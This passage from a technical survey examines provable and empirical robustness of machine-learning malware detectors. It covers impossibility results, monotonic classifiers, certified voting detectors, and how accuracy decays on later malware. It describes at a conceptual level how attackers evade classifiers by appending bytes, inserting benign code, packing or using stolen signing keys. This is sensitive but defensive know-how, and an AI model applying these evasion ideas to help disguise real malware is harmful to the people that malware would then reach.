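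Under these assumptions, the guarantee covers unseen variants of any size and does not depend on a test set or a distribution. However, the detector needs *M* as an input. Dalla Preda and colleagues state that they are concerned with variants of existing malware, and a program with a new kind of malicious behaviour has no template to match. The guarantee may not even cover a new program that does familiar harm. For example, two programmers who independently write software to lock a victim's files could use different encryption methods, and their programs would then pass through quite different states.

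### Cohen's undecidability argument

Could a better tool close these gaps and recognise malicious behaviour in any form? Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that no perfect one can exist, at least for viruses, which are programs that infect other programs by inserting copies of themselves. The argument, which *Cure of Computer Viruses* on Cohen's website sets out with a short sketch of a program, is a proof by contradiction:

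1. Suppose that a procedure *D* always finishes and correctly decides whether any given program is a virus.
2. Someone could then write a program *CV* that contains *D* and applies it to *CV* itself.
3. *CV* infects other programs if *D* answers "not a virus", and does nothing if *D* answers "virus".
4. If *D* answers "virus", *CV* never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and *D* is wrong.
5. If *D* answers "not a virus", *CV* infects other programs, so it is a virus and *D* is wrong again.

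Since *D* is wrong either way, no such procedure exists. The same argument works for behaviors other than infection, such as deleting files or stealing passwords.

Cohen's proof leaves open whether each virus might have its own perfect detector. Chess and White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* shows that some viruses have none, even if the analyst has a copy of the virus. Under their definition, an algorithm detects a virus if it finishes on every program and returns "true" for exactly the infected ones. The proof uses a virus that can change form as it spreads. For every candidate detector, some form of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what it predicts. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) counts this result and Cohen's theorem among the most important impossibility results in the field.

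### Allowing false alarms

Both results concern detectors that never make a mistake. A detector that labels everything malicious never misses a virus, and Cohen's argument shows only that it must raise false alarms. The same is true of a less extreme detector that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. It would block *CV*, which would then do nothing, so there would be one false alarm and no infection.

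A detector with full semantic robustness cannot distinguish malware from other programs, even if it is allowed to make mistakes. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. By Rice's theorem, a standard result about computation, a detector that always finishes and gives equivalent programs the same label must give every program the same label.

To see why, suppose that such a detector labels some program *M* "malicious" and a program that runs forever without output "benign". For any computation *Q*, we can write a program that first runs *Q* without output and then behaves like *M*. If *Q* finishes, this program is equivalent to *M*, so the detector labels it "malicious". If *Q* never finishes, the program runs forever without output, so the detector labels it "benign". We could therefore use the detector to determine whether any computation finishes, which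 Turing proved no algorithm can do. If the detector instead labels the program that runs forever "malicious", the same argument works with a benign program in place of *M*.

The cautious detector avoids this problem because it treats only malware consistently. It blocks every malicious program in every form, but it may accept one version of a harmless program and block an equivalent version that is harder to analyse. The theorems don't show how often this would happen with ordinary software. This is only a guess, but the false alarm rate would probably be very high because most commercial programs are far too complicated to prove harmless.

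Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a defender could follow a program through every state it can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

### Restricting the transformations

One way to redefine the problem is to cover a limited set of changes exactly. Suppose that a clean-up step *n* removes every trace of them, so that *n*(*T*(*x*)) = *n*(*x*) for every file *x* and every permitted change *T*. A detector that reads only the cleaned file then satisfies

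*f*(*n*(*T*(*x*))) = *f*(*n*(*x*))

for all files, including those that nobody has seen. None of the impossibility results rules this out, because *n* doesn't have to recognise every program with the same behaviour.

A simple case is the overlay, which is data at the end of a Windows program file that the loader ignores. If the scanner removes the overlay before running the detector, an attacker can't change the label by appending data there, no matter how much. But a program can read its own overlay while it runs. Some installers keep their data there, and malware could keep its harmful code there, so the scanner may be discarding the best evidence.

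Other clean-up steps are harder to build. No tool can recognise every inserted block of code that has no effect, by an argument like the one for Rice's theorem. A real tool might recognise a fixed list of patterns, and the guarantee would cover only insertions that match them. If an attacker can only add material, the defender can also use the ordering this creates among programs instead of trying to undo the change.

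Malware authors usually combine several obfuscations, so a defender would want to combine several abstractions. Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that if one abstraction is complete for one obfuscation, a second is complete for another, and applying the two abstractions in either order gives the same result, then using both is complete for the two obfuscations together. If the order matters, the theorem does not apply, and the defender has to prove completeness for the combination separately.

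## Detectors whose score can only rise

Adding material to a program is easy and rarely breaks it, while removing material can stop it from working. Monotonic detectors exploit this difference by using a maliciousness score that never falls when a feature value rises. If an attacker can only raise feature values, a detected program stays detected after any number of changes. Chen and colleagues proved monotonicity for chosen features as one of their five properties, whereas the detectors in this section are meant to be monotonic in every feature they use.

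### A three-feature example

Suppose a detector gives each program a score of 2*s* + *k* + 3*u*, where *s* is the number of suspicious functions the program imports, *k* is its number of sections, and *u* is 1 if it lacks a signature from a trusted company and 0 if it has one. The detector labels a program malicious if its score is 12 or above. The table shows several changes to a malicious program *M*.

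| Program | (*s*, *k*, *u*) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | (4, 3, 1) | 14 | malicious |
| *M* with five more sections | (4, 8, 1) | 19 | malicious |
| *M* with five more sections and ten more imports | (14, 8, 1) | 39 | malicious |
| *M* rewritten to avoid two of its imports | (2, 3, 1) | 10 | benign |

An attacker who only adds material can turn *M* into any program with *s* ≥ 4, *k* ≥ 3 and *u* = 1. This set has no upper limit, but its lowest score is 14, the score of *M* itself. The defender can therefore certify the whole set by scoring *M* alone. The guarantee doesn't cover the last row, where the author removed something.

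As with the high-confidence property, a benign label means that nobody could have made the file by adding material to a program the detector catches.

The drawback of a monotonic detector is that it has to ignore some useful evidence. A harmless program with the same three measurements as *M* gets the same label. An ordinary detector might recognise the harmless program by its commercial-looking text, but an attacker can add such text to malware, so a monotonic detector can't treat it as evidence that a program is harmless.

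### Sorting features by what an attacker can change

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, assessed how easily an attacker could change each of an existing detector's features, all of them yes/no. They dropped every feature that an attacker could easily change in both directions. This left 8 of 13 categories, and about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

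Many of the features needed rewriting first:

- An attacker can easily replace an import listed in the file with one that the program loads while running. Incer and colleagues merged the two into a single feature for each library.
- Switching from one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) to another would turn one feature off and another on. They replaced these with one feature for the use of any packer.
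- Attackers can easily strip a signature but can't easily get one from a trusted company. The feature is therefore 1 when the signature is missing. A signer counted as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and had passed a manual check.
- The number of files a program opens became a series of features such as "at least 32", which extra file operations can only turn on.

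They dropped the network addresses a program contacts, because an attacker can simply move to another server.

Incer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on VirusTotal data from 2011 to 2014 and tested them on files scanned just after each training period. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9% false alarms. The researchers call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The monotonic detector also lacked half the features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the missing features and the monotonic constraint each lowered detection.

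The defender can avoid much of this loss by running both detectors and flagging a file when either one does. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotonic detector caught 56% of malware, and an attacker cannot undo those detections by adding to the files. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker may be able to evade those detections.

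The guarantee depends on judgements about what is "not trivial" for an attacker, and some of these could be wrong. For example, an attacker with a signing key stolen from a trusted company could lower a feature that the analysis treats as impossible to lower.

### Non-negative networks

A detector that adds up weighted features is monotonic if none of the weights is negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, enforced this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. With non-negative features *x*, weights *w* and a negative constant *b*, the detector labels a file malicious if

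*w*·*x* ≥ |*b*|.

Features that suggest a file is harmless get a weight of zero. They still help to set *b* during training, but they can't offset evidence that a new file is malicious.

Their simplest detector looked for particular six-byte sequences. Before the change, appending the 41 most benign-looking sequences let every malicious file tested evade it. Afterwards, no appended sequence could help a file evade it. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.1%, mostly because the share of malware detected dropped from 98.7% to 88.5%.

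The same constraint did not make MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, fully monotonic. An attack that appends bytes to a file evaded the ordinary version on 95.4% of files and the non-negative version on 0.6%. Fleshman and colleagues traced the remaining evasions to the padding that MalConv adds after a short file to bring it to a fixed length. Malware in the training data tended to be smaller than benign software, so the trained network raised the score slightly for padding. Appended bytes, even random ones, replaced some of the padding and lowered the score.

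*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) describes a more general problem, which is that MalConv first converts each byte into eight learned numbers. Replacing one byte with another can lower some of these numbers, whatever the sign of the weights. Later studies evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending bytes.

Their own detector, Mal2GCN, represents a program as a graph of functions that call each other, and counts the system calls and text strings inside each function. Restricting the detector to non-negative weights lowered its accuracy only from 97.4% to 96.4%. It caught all 2,000 altered programs in one test, although all of those programs came from the source code of a single malicious tool.

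However, Mal2GCN averages over a program's functions, so its proof holds only if the graph stays the same. If two functions have values of 6 and 2, their average is 4. If an attacker adds two functions with values of 0, the average falls to 2. The guarantee therefore covers code added inside existing functions, but not necessarily new functions.

A network also needs the constraint in every layer, because an unconstrained earlier layer can subtract benign evidence from malicious evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggested that a non-negative final layer with non-negative inputs would be enough. But when Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro constrained only the output layer of an Android detector in *More Is Never Less* (2026), their strongest attack still evaded it every time.

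The method can work well when the features are yes/no facts and all the weights are non-negative. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) reports that this restriction reduced evasion of an Android detector from 96.7% to zero. The detector missed 6.29% of malware both before and after the change, while false alarms rose from 0.21% to 0.75%. Penalising negative weights in training instead of forbidding them gave worse results on all three measures.

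*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* also applies the idea to logs of a running program's behaviour, where each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. The detector can therefore raise an alarm partway through a run, and later activity can't reverse it.

### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft described its use of the method in *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad* (2019). Following Incer and colleagues' paper, it added monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018. By the time of the post, it had three in use. One was protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

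Microsoft's example is LockerGoga, ransomware whose authors signed it with a certificate from a recognised authority. Criminals sometimes obtain such certificates by impersonating a registered business. An ordinary model may treat the signature as evidence that a file is harmless, but Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates. This is more cautious than Incer and colleagues' approach, which still treats signatures from a short list of companies as evidence that a file is harmless.

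Microsoft's monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both and feeds all the results into a final model. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on how the final model combines those results. If an alarm from a monotonic model is always enough to block a file, adding material to the file can't undo the block. If the final model weighs the scores against each other, added material could lower an ordinary model's score enough to outweigh the monotonic model's alarm.

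### An ordering of programs

These examples show that "the attacker can only add" has to be true of the features, not just of the program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, turns this into a formal condition. Let *M* now stand for the set of changes available to an attacker. For two programs *P* and *P*′, write

*P* ≼ *P*′

if some sequence of changes in *M* turns *P* into *P*′. This relation is a preorder, meaning that every program is related to itself (the attacker changes nothing) and that if *P* ≼ *P*′ and *P*′ ≼ *P*″, then *P* ≼ *P*″ (the attacker makes one set of changes after the other). Two programs may be unrelated because neither can become the other. Two different programs may also each be reachable from the other, for instance if the attacker can rename a section and then change the name back.

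Let φ(*P*) be the program's feature vector, *f* the function that scores it and τ the threshold for a malicious label. The detector is robust if, whenever *P* ≼ *P*′,

*f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ implies *f*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ τ.

Proposition 1 states that a detector is robust if two conditions hold: no change in *M* lowers any feature, and *f* never falls when features rise. The proof takes three steps:

1. If *P* ≼ *P*′, the first condition gives φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P*′) in every feature.
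2. The second condition then gives *f*(φ(*P*)) ≤ *f*(φ(*P*′)).
3. So if the score of *P* is at least τ, the score of *P*′ is too.

The proof doesn't use a test set, a distribution or a limit on the number of changes. The hard part is establishing the first condition, which has to hold for every program and every change in *M*. This condition also implies that any change the attacker can reverse must leave every feature unchanged. If *P* and *P*′ can each be turned into the other, each feature's value for *P* must be both at most and at least its value for *P*′, so the two values are equal.

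Proportions usually violate the first condition. If 300 of the 1,000 bytes in a program's text strings have a particular value, adding 500 bytes with other values lowers that value's share from 30% to 20%, while its count stays at 300. For this reason, *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes a winning defence in an evasion competition, uses absolute counts of byte patterns in its monotonic model.

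Entropy, a measure of how random data looks, has the same problem. A section of 1,024 bytes in which each of the 256 byte values appears four times has an average entropy of 8 bits per byte, the maximum. Appending 1,024 zeros lowers the average to about 5 bits, but the total, which is the average times the length, rises from 8,192 to about 10,200 bits. Total section entropy is one of the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues chose by hand. Others include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs that someone has removed a signature.

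### Does every robust detector have this form?

Proposition 2 is meant as a converse. It states that for any robust detector there are functions *g* and *h* such that

*f*∘φ = (*f*∘*h*)∘(*g*∘φ),

where *f*∘*h* is monotonic. In other words, *g* converts the original features into new ones, and a monotonic function of these gives the same scores as before.

The proof ranks feature vectors by their scores and assumes that, because the detector is robust, no change in *M* can move a program down the ranking. This doesn't follow from the definition of robustness, which only requires the score to stay at or above the threshold. Suppose a detector gives every program with at least three suspicious imports a score of 10, minus one point for each commercial-looking string, up to four points. All other programs score 0, and the threshold is 3. Adding imports or strings can never make this detector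 miss a program it catches, so it is robust against such additions, but adding four strings can move a program down the ranking by lowering its score from 10 to 6.

The equation is still true, but it holds for every detector, robust or not, because we can let *g* be the score, and *f*∘*h* then returns it. The defender also needs the new features never to decrease under changes in *M*, and the proof of that relies on the mistaken assumption.

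The argument works if the score is replaced by the label, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. By the definition of robustness, no change in *M* can turn a 1 into a 0, so the label is a feature that never falls. A detector that takes this feature as its only input and outputs it unchanged is monotonic and makes the same decisions as the original. Herzog and colleagues cite the result as showing that monotonicity is necessary for robustness, which is true of the label but not of the score.

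The repaired converse shows that, with the right features, a defender can consider only monotonic detectors without excluding any robust decision rule. But it doesn't help the defender find those features, because the only feature it supplies is the output of a robust detector, which the defender would already need to have.

### ERDALT's linear layer

Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Their framework, ERDALT ("Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation"), starts from cases in which an attack lowers one feature and raises another.

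Suppose *a* and *b* count a program's calls to two interchangeable system functions. Replacing a call to either function with a call to the other lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1. Their sum stays the same, so a monotonic detector can safely use *a* + *b*.

ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. An edit's perturbation vector, δ, is the change it makes to the features. The network's first layer, *L*, computes weighted sums of the features, and training pushes its weights towards values that make every output of *L*(δ) zero or positive for every recorded δ. A monotonic network then scores the outputs of *L*.

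If an attacker makes several edits, the total change in the features is the sum of their perturbation vectors. Because *L* is linear,

*L*(φ(*P*′)) − *L*(φ(*P*)) = *L*(δ₁) + … + *L*(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The inputs to the monotonic network therefore can't fall, so the score can't either. This is Proposition 3, which assumes that the set of possible perturbation vectors is finite and known during training.

The set has to be known because training does not restrict how the score responds to changes missing from the recorded attacks. If those attacks contain only replacements, −(*a* + *b*) satisfies the constraint just as well as *a* + *b*, but an attacker could lower −(*a* + *b*) by adding calls. Including an addition such as (0, +1) among the recorded attacks rules out −(*a* + *b*).

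The set has to be finite so that training can consider every vector in it. A finite set works if an edit changes the features by the same amount in every program, which is true of simple counts but not of proportions. In the earlier example, adding 500 bytes lowered a share from 30% to 20%. If the text had contained 3,000 such bytes out of 10,000, the same addition would have lowered the share only to 28.6%. The proof also covers any change that is a sum of non-negative multiples of the recorded vectors, but new attacks may not have this form.

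Training also enforces the constraint only through a penalty, so the finished layer may violate it slightly. The defender can check for violations by applying *L* to each recorded vector. Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

### Results on families left out of training

Gimenez and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 benign programs. The test set had 55,000 malicious programs from 550 other families and 4,611 benign ones. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

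To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, limiting each attack to one minute. The last column of the table gives the share of programs for which every attack failed.

| Features | Detector | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | monotonic network | 69.0% | 100% |
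| 40 chosen by hand | monotonic trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | monotonic network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER | ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| EMBER, without features that recorded attacks lowered | monotonic trees | 86.7% | 100% |

The monotonic network with hand-chosen features has the guarantee of Proposition 1, but its AUC of 69.0% is poor. The ordinary network with the same features also resisted every attack and had a much higher AUC. Its resistance is unproven, so a better attack might succeed, but the monotonic constraint showed no benefit in these tests. Even a perfect result on 200 programs shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 98.5% of detected programs would still be detected after the same eight attacks.

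ERDALT detected malware much better, with an AUC of 93.0%, but at least one attack succeeded against 4% of the programs. It learned from 1,033 attack examples, and the attacks in the experiments came from a single published toolkit, so it may be less robust against an attacker who uses different changes. A simpler alternative, shown in the last row of the table, is to drop every feature that a recorded attack had lowered. With monotonic trees, this stopped all the attacks but gave a lower AUC than ERDALT.

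On the full EMBER list, the monotonic network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. EMBER includes proportions, which additions can lower, so the first condition of Proposition 1 fails. The constraint may even make evasion easier, because when an attack lowers a feature, a monotonic detector's score can only fall or stay the same, while an ordinary detector's score might rise. The constraint also restricts what the network can learn. Decision trees were almost as robust with the constraint (73.5%) as without it (75.0%).

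### Keeping the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues have since built MalSets, an Android malware detector that loses less detection performance to monotonicity. It treats an app as a set of text strings that name its permissions, system calls and other features. A language model converts each string into a list of numbers, and a small network reduces each list to 200 values. MalSets then takes the highest value at each of the 200 positions across all strings and adds these up with non-negative weights.

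With two positions instead of 200, an app whose strings have the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) gets (0.9, 0.4), the maximum at each position. Adding a string with the values (0.3, 0.7) changes this to (0.9, 0.7). An added string can never lower a maximum, so only the final weights need a constraint, not the network that processes the strings.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacks could insert up to 100 fragments of benign code into each malicious app. The table shows F1, a score that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

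| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Evaded by strongest attack, ordinary | Evaded by strongest attack, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

The constraint still lowers MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth, but the constrained version does slightly better than the ordinary versions of the other three detectors. One reason is that MalSets can process strings that never appeared in training, while the other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000 features.

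A fixed feature list also creates a limit that no training method can overcome. If a benign app has every listed feature of a malicious one, plus some others, a monotonic detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't catch the malware without also raising a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues found that, with the 10,000-feature list, this applied to 32% of the malware, but only 3% when the detector could read every string.

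### What carries over to new families

Proposition 1's guarantee covers malware families nobody has seen, because the proof doesn't refer to families. If the monotonic detector catches a program from one of the 550 unfamiliar families, no sequence of changes in *M* will hide it. The share of malware protected therefore equals the share detected, whereas Chen and colleagues' high-confidence property protects only programs that score well above the threshold.

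But the proof gives no reason to expect the detector to catch a new family in the first place. The evidence on detection comes from experiments, and an AUC of 69.0% on unfamiliar families suggests that the detector, with its hand-chosen features and monotonic network, would miss a lot of malware at any tolerable false alarm rate.

The threat model may also fail for new malware. Gimenez and colleagues chose their 40 features for an attacker without the source code, such as a criminal who rents malware from its developer. The developer has the source code and can remove or replace an import. Packing can also hide a program's imports and text from a static detector without removing any of the program's behaviour. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their threat model, and Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation.

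Even so, the guarantee rules out the easiest way to reuse detected malware, which is to pad it. The attacker has to rewrite or conceal part of the program instead, which usually takes more skill.

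## How certified detectors perform on later malware

Measuring how much new malware a certified detector still catches requires testing it on files that are newer than its training files. Most published results use test files from the same period as the training files, so they only show how well the detector handles unseen files from that period. Huang and colleagues split both of their collections at random, one of which, VTFeed, covers just two weeks in 2020. Giri and colleagues also split their files without regard to date.

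### Thirty detectors on files from 2019 to 2022

The broadest evidence on later files comes from EXE-Bench, which Ponte and colleagues published in July 2026. They trained 30 detectors on the same 600,000 or so Windows programs, all from 2017 or earlier, and gave each detector four scores between 0 and 1:

- Initial accuracy is the F1 score on test files from the same collection.
- Later accuracy is the F1 score on files dated January 2019 to April 2022, averaged over ten four-month periods in proportion to the number of files in each.
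- Attack resistance is the share of altered malware that the detector still catches, averaged over changes from a few bytes to several megabytes.
- Speed is e^(−*t*), where *t* is the average number of seconds needed to scan a file on an ordinary processor.

Six of the 30 detectors have no certificate. The other 24 are certifiable versions of four neural networks. Four of each network's six versions vote over chunks of the file, one votes over copies with randomly deleted bytes (RS-Del), and one votes over copies with randomly masked bytes. The two detectors with the best overall scores are a set of decision trees that uses the EMBER features and a network called BBDnn. The table shows both, along with BBDnn's certifiable versions.

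| Detector | Initial accuracy | Later accuracy | Attack resistance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn without a certificate | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, chunks of fixed size | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| BBDnn, fixed number of chunks | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| BBDnn, chunks from random places | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, chunks in sequence | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
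| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| BBDnn, random masking | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

On later files, the version with fixed-size chunks does almost as well as BBDnn. Ponte and colleagues suggest this is because headers change less over the years than code does. That seems plausible only if a file has few chunks, since the header's chunk gets one vote like any other. The deletion version starts slightly ahead of BBDnn but falls to 0.58 on later files. Under attack, all six certifiable versions do clearly worse than the network without a certificate.

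The other three networks give a more mixed picture. Each cell shows later accuracy, followed by attack resistance.

| Network | No certificate | Fixed-size chunks | Fixed number of chunks | Random deletion | Random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.53 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| NGramConv | 0.70 / 0.06 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.04 |
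| AvastStyleConv | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 0.53 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.12 |

Of the 24 certifiable versions, 10 beat their base network on later files and 11 beat it under attack. Both counts include all six versions of AvastStyleConv, whose base network hardly worked on later files. Of the other 18 versions, only four did better on later files and five under attack.

Later F1 scores of 0.5 or 0.6 are poor, because a detector that flags every file gets 0.67 if half of the files are malicious. The later scores depend heavily on one period, because 43% of the later files date from the first four months of 2022. For the six detectors with the best later scores, F1 rose and fell from one period to the next rather than declining steadily.

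The detectors' false alarm rates differ too. Ponte and colleagues set the ordinary detectors to a false alarm rate of 1%, but left the certifiable ones on a simple majority vote to avoid interfering with their certificates. This precaution was unnecessary for at least RS-Del, because its radius formula works with any threshold.

### Why added benign content sways a vote

Ponte and colleagues think the voting detectors resist attacks poorly because some attacks insert material from benign programs. A detector that votes over chunks classifies each chunk separately, so enough benign chunks can outvote a malicious program's original chunks even if none of the original votes change.

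Using a fixed number of chunks doesn't solve the problem. If the detector always cuts a file into 12 chunks, doubling the file's size with benign material leaves the original program with only about six. Random deletion has a similar weakness, because about half the bytes in each copy then come from the benign material.

BBDnn processes only 100 KB of a file, so it never reads much of the inserted material. That may be a large part of why it scores high without a certificate. It might do much worse against an attack that concentrates on the part it reads.

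### What the attack scores can't show

The low attack scores are consistent with the certificates, which don't cover the largest insertions. The attack score also gives almost no weight to the small edits that RS-Del certifies, because it averages over every size up to the largest in the benchmark. If the largest edit were 5 MB, edits of up to 128 bytes would make up about 0.003% of the range. A detector could therefore resist every edit its certificate covers and still score close to zero.

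The scores may even overstate how well the certifiable detectors resist evasion. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computation, so Ponte and colleagues reused altered files from attacks on other detectors. An attacker who could query a certifiable detector would probably evade it more often.

The benchmark also doesn't test attacks and drift together. The 5,000 programs used for the attacks came from the original test set, so the attack scores apply to malware from 2017 or earlier.

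The dates of the later files are also uncertain, because they come from a timestamp inside each file, which a malware author can falsify. Ponte and colleagues discarded impossible dates and checked VirusTotal for better ones, but it had only a third of the files. For 45% of those, the first submission came after the collection date the dataset's author gave, so the submission date couldn't show when the program first appeared.

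EXE-Bench doesn't report certified accuracy. RS-Del needs about 4,000 copies of each file to compute a certificate, while the benchmark used 100 copies to choose a label.

### The cost of scanning

Using random copies slows detection even without certificates. BBDnn's speed score of 0.98 corresponds to about 0.02 seconds per file, while its deletion version's score of 0.05 corresponds to about 3 seconds. At the same speed per copy, 4,000 copies would take two minutes. The deletion version ranked 22nd overall, but it would have ranked fourth if Ponte and colleagues had ignored speed.

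Huang and colleagues took 500 hours to fully certify the 27,832 test files in VTFeed on a machine with a graphics card, or about 65 seconds per file. The same network without smoothing took four minutes to process all of them. At 65 seconds per file, certifying the 4.7 million new malicious files that Microsoft counts each day would require about 3,500 such machines running around the clock. Huang and colleagues hadn't optimised their code, so a commercial product could probably be much faster, but it would still have to process 4,000 copies of each file.

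Chunk voting is far faster. The versions of BBDnn with fixed-size chunks or a fixed number of chunks take about 0.01 seconds per file, and the votes that determine the label also provide the certificate. Of the two methods, only chunk voting looks practical for a scanner that has to certify every file on arrival.

Training time matters too, because drift makes retraining necessary. Ponte and colleagues took about seven hours to extract the EMBER features and then four minutes to train the tree model. BBDnn with fixed-size chunks took five hours to train, and MalConv with random masking took 146 hours.

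### Learning features that last

A detector would need less retraining if it relied on features that change slowly. *TIF* presents a training method with this aim. The method divides the training apps by month and penalises the network if the adjustments that would reduce its errors differ from month to month. This favours features that indicate malware in every month over those that work well only on average.

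The paper gives the example of Airpush, a family of Android adware. Versions from different years use different code, but they all fetch advertisements from a server and keep running in the background. A detector that recognises this behaviour should be better at detecting the next version than one that has learned to look for a particular function in the code.

Three detectors were trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to June 2025. The table shows their average F1 with and without the method.

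| Detector reads | 2015, ordinary | 2015, with TIF | 2025, ordinary | 2025, with TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, function calls and other app features | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.616 | 0.654 |
| Graph of function calls | 0.842 | 0.902 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| Text of permissions | 0.771 | 0.833 | 0.547 | 0.588 |

The method helps, but all three detectors still lose much of their accuracy over the decade. It helps less with new malware families. By the end of the test period, it had raised the first detector's score from 0.714 to 0.756 on families in the training data, but only from 0.658 to 0.682 on new ones.

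In a separate test on apps from 2015 to 2021, a detector was updated with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its F1 fell below 0.90. TIF reduced the number of updates from 65 to 38. This result is idealised because a real defender doesn't know the F1 without first labelling the new apps.

TIF provides no certificate. A feature may have stayed the same for ten years only because malware authors had no reason to change it, and they would have a reason if detectors came to depend on it. A defender who wanted both stability over time and resistance to attack would need features that are also hard for attackers to change.

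### Drift and attack together

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven types of Android detector on apps from 2021 or 2022. They then added code from benign apps to malware the detectors had caught, so that it would evade them. The attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the training year, 78.7% from the following year, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. So as a detector ages, even the malware it still catches becomes easier to hide.

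To make the detectors more robust, McFadden and colleagues used 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round, a new simulated attacker learned to evade the detector, and the altered apps it produced went into the training data. Afterwards, a newly trained attacker with full access to the detector succeeded on 9.9% of malware. The training also lowered F1 on unaltered apps in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%.

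They then compared ways of combining this training with monthly updates, in which the detector learned from 400 newly labelled apps. The table shows averages over the test period. An attacker with limited access sees only the detector's labels.

| Defence | F1 | Attack success, full access | Attack success, limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
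| Adversarial training | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates that include newly altered malware | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates nearly double the F1 score but barely hinder the attacker. They also undo part of the protection from earlier adversarial training unless every update includes altered malware. But the attackers in this table kept their initial strategies. The newly trained attacker's 9.9%, compared with the 0.1% in the table, suggests that the results in the last row would also be worse against an attacker who kept learning.

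The protection depends even more on what the attacker can add. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker the same half of the available code fragments, and the attack succeeded on 8.7% of malware. When they gave the attacker the other half as well, the attack succeeded on 91.3%. A monotonic detector doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers every addition.

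For Windows malware, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports a similar dependence on the type of attack. The study used malware from March to December 2024. Between 27% and 50% of each month's families were absent from the previous month in the data. The detector converts each file to an image. Every month from July to November, the researchers trained it on malware from the spring plus 500 recent files, then tested it on the following month's malware.

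Researchers compared several kinds of adversarial training under two attacks. One makes small changes to the pixels of an image that represents the program, and the changed image may not correspond to any working program. The other rewrites the program itself while preserving its behaviour.

| Altered examples in training | Unaltered malware caught | Evaded by pixel changes | Evaded by rewriting |
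|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Images with changed pixels | 66.6% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Rewritten recent malware | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Rewritten recent and older malware | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

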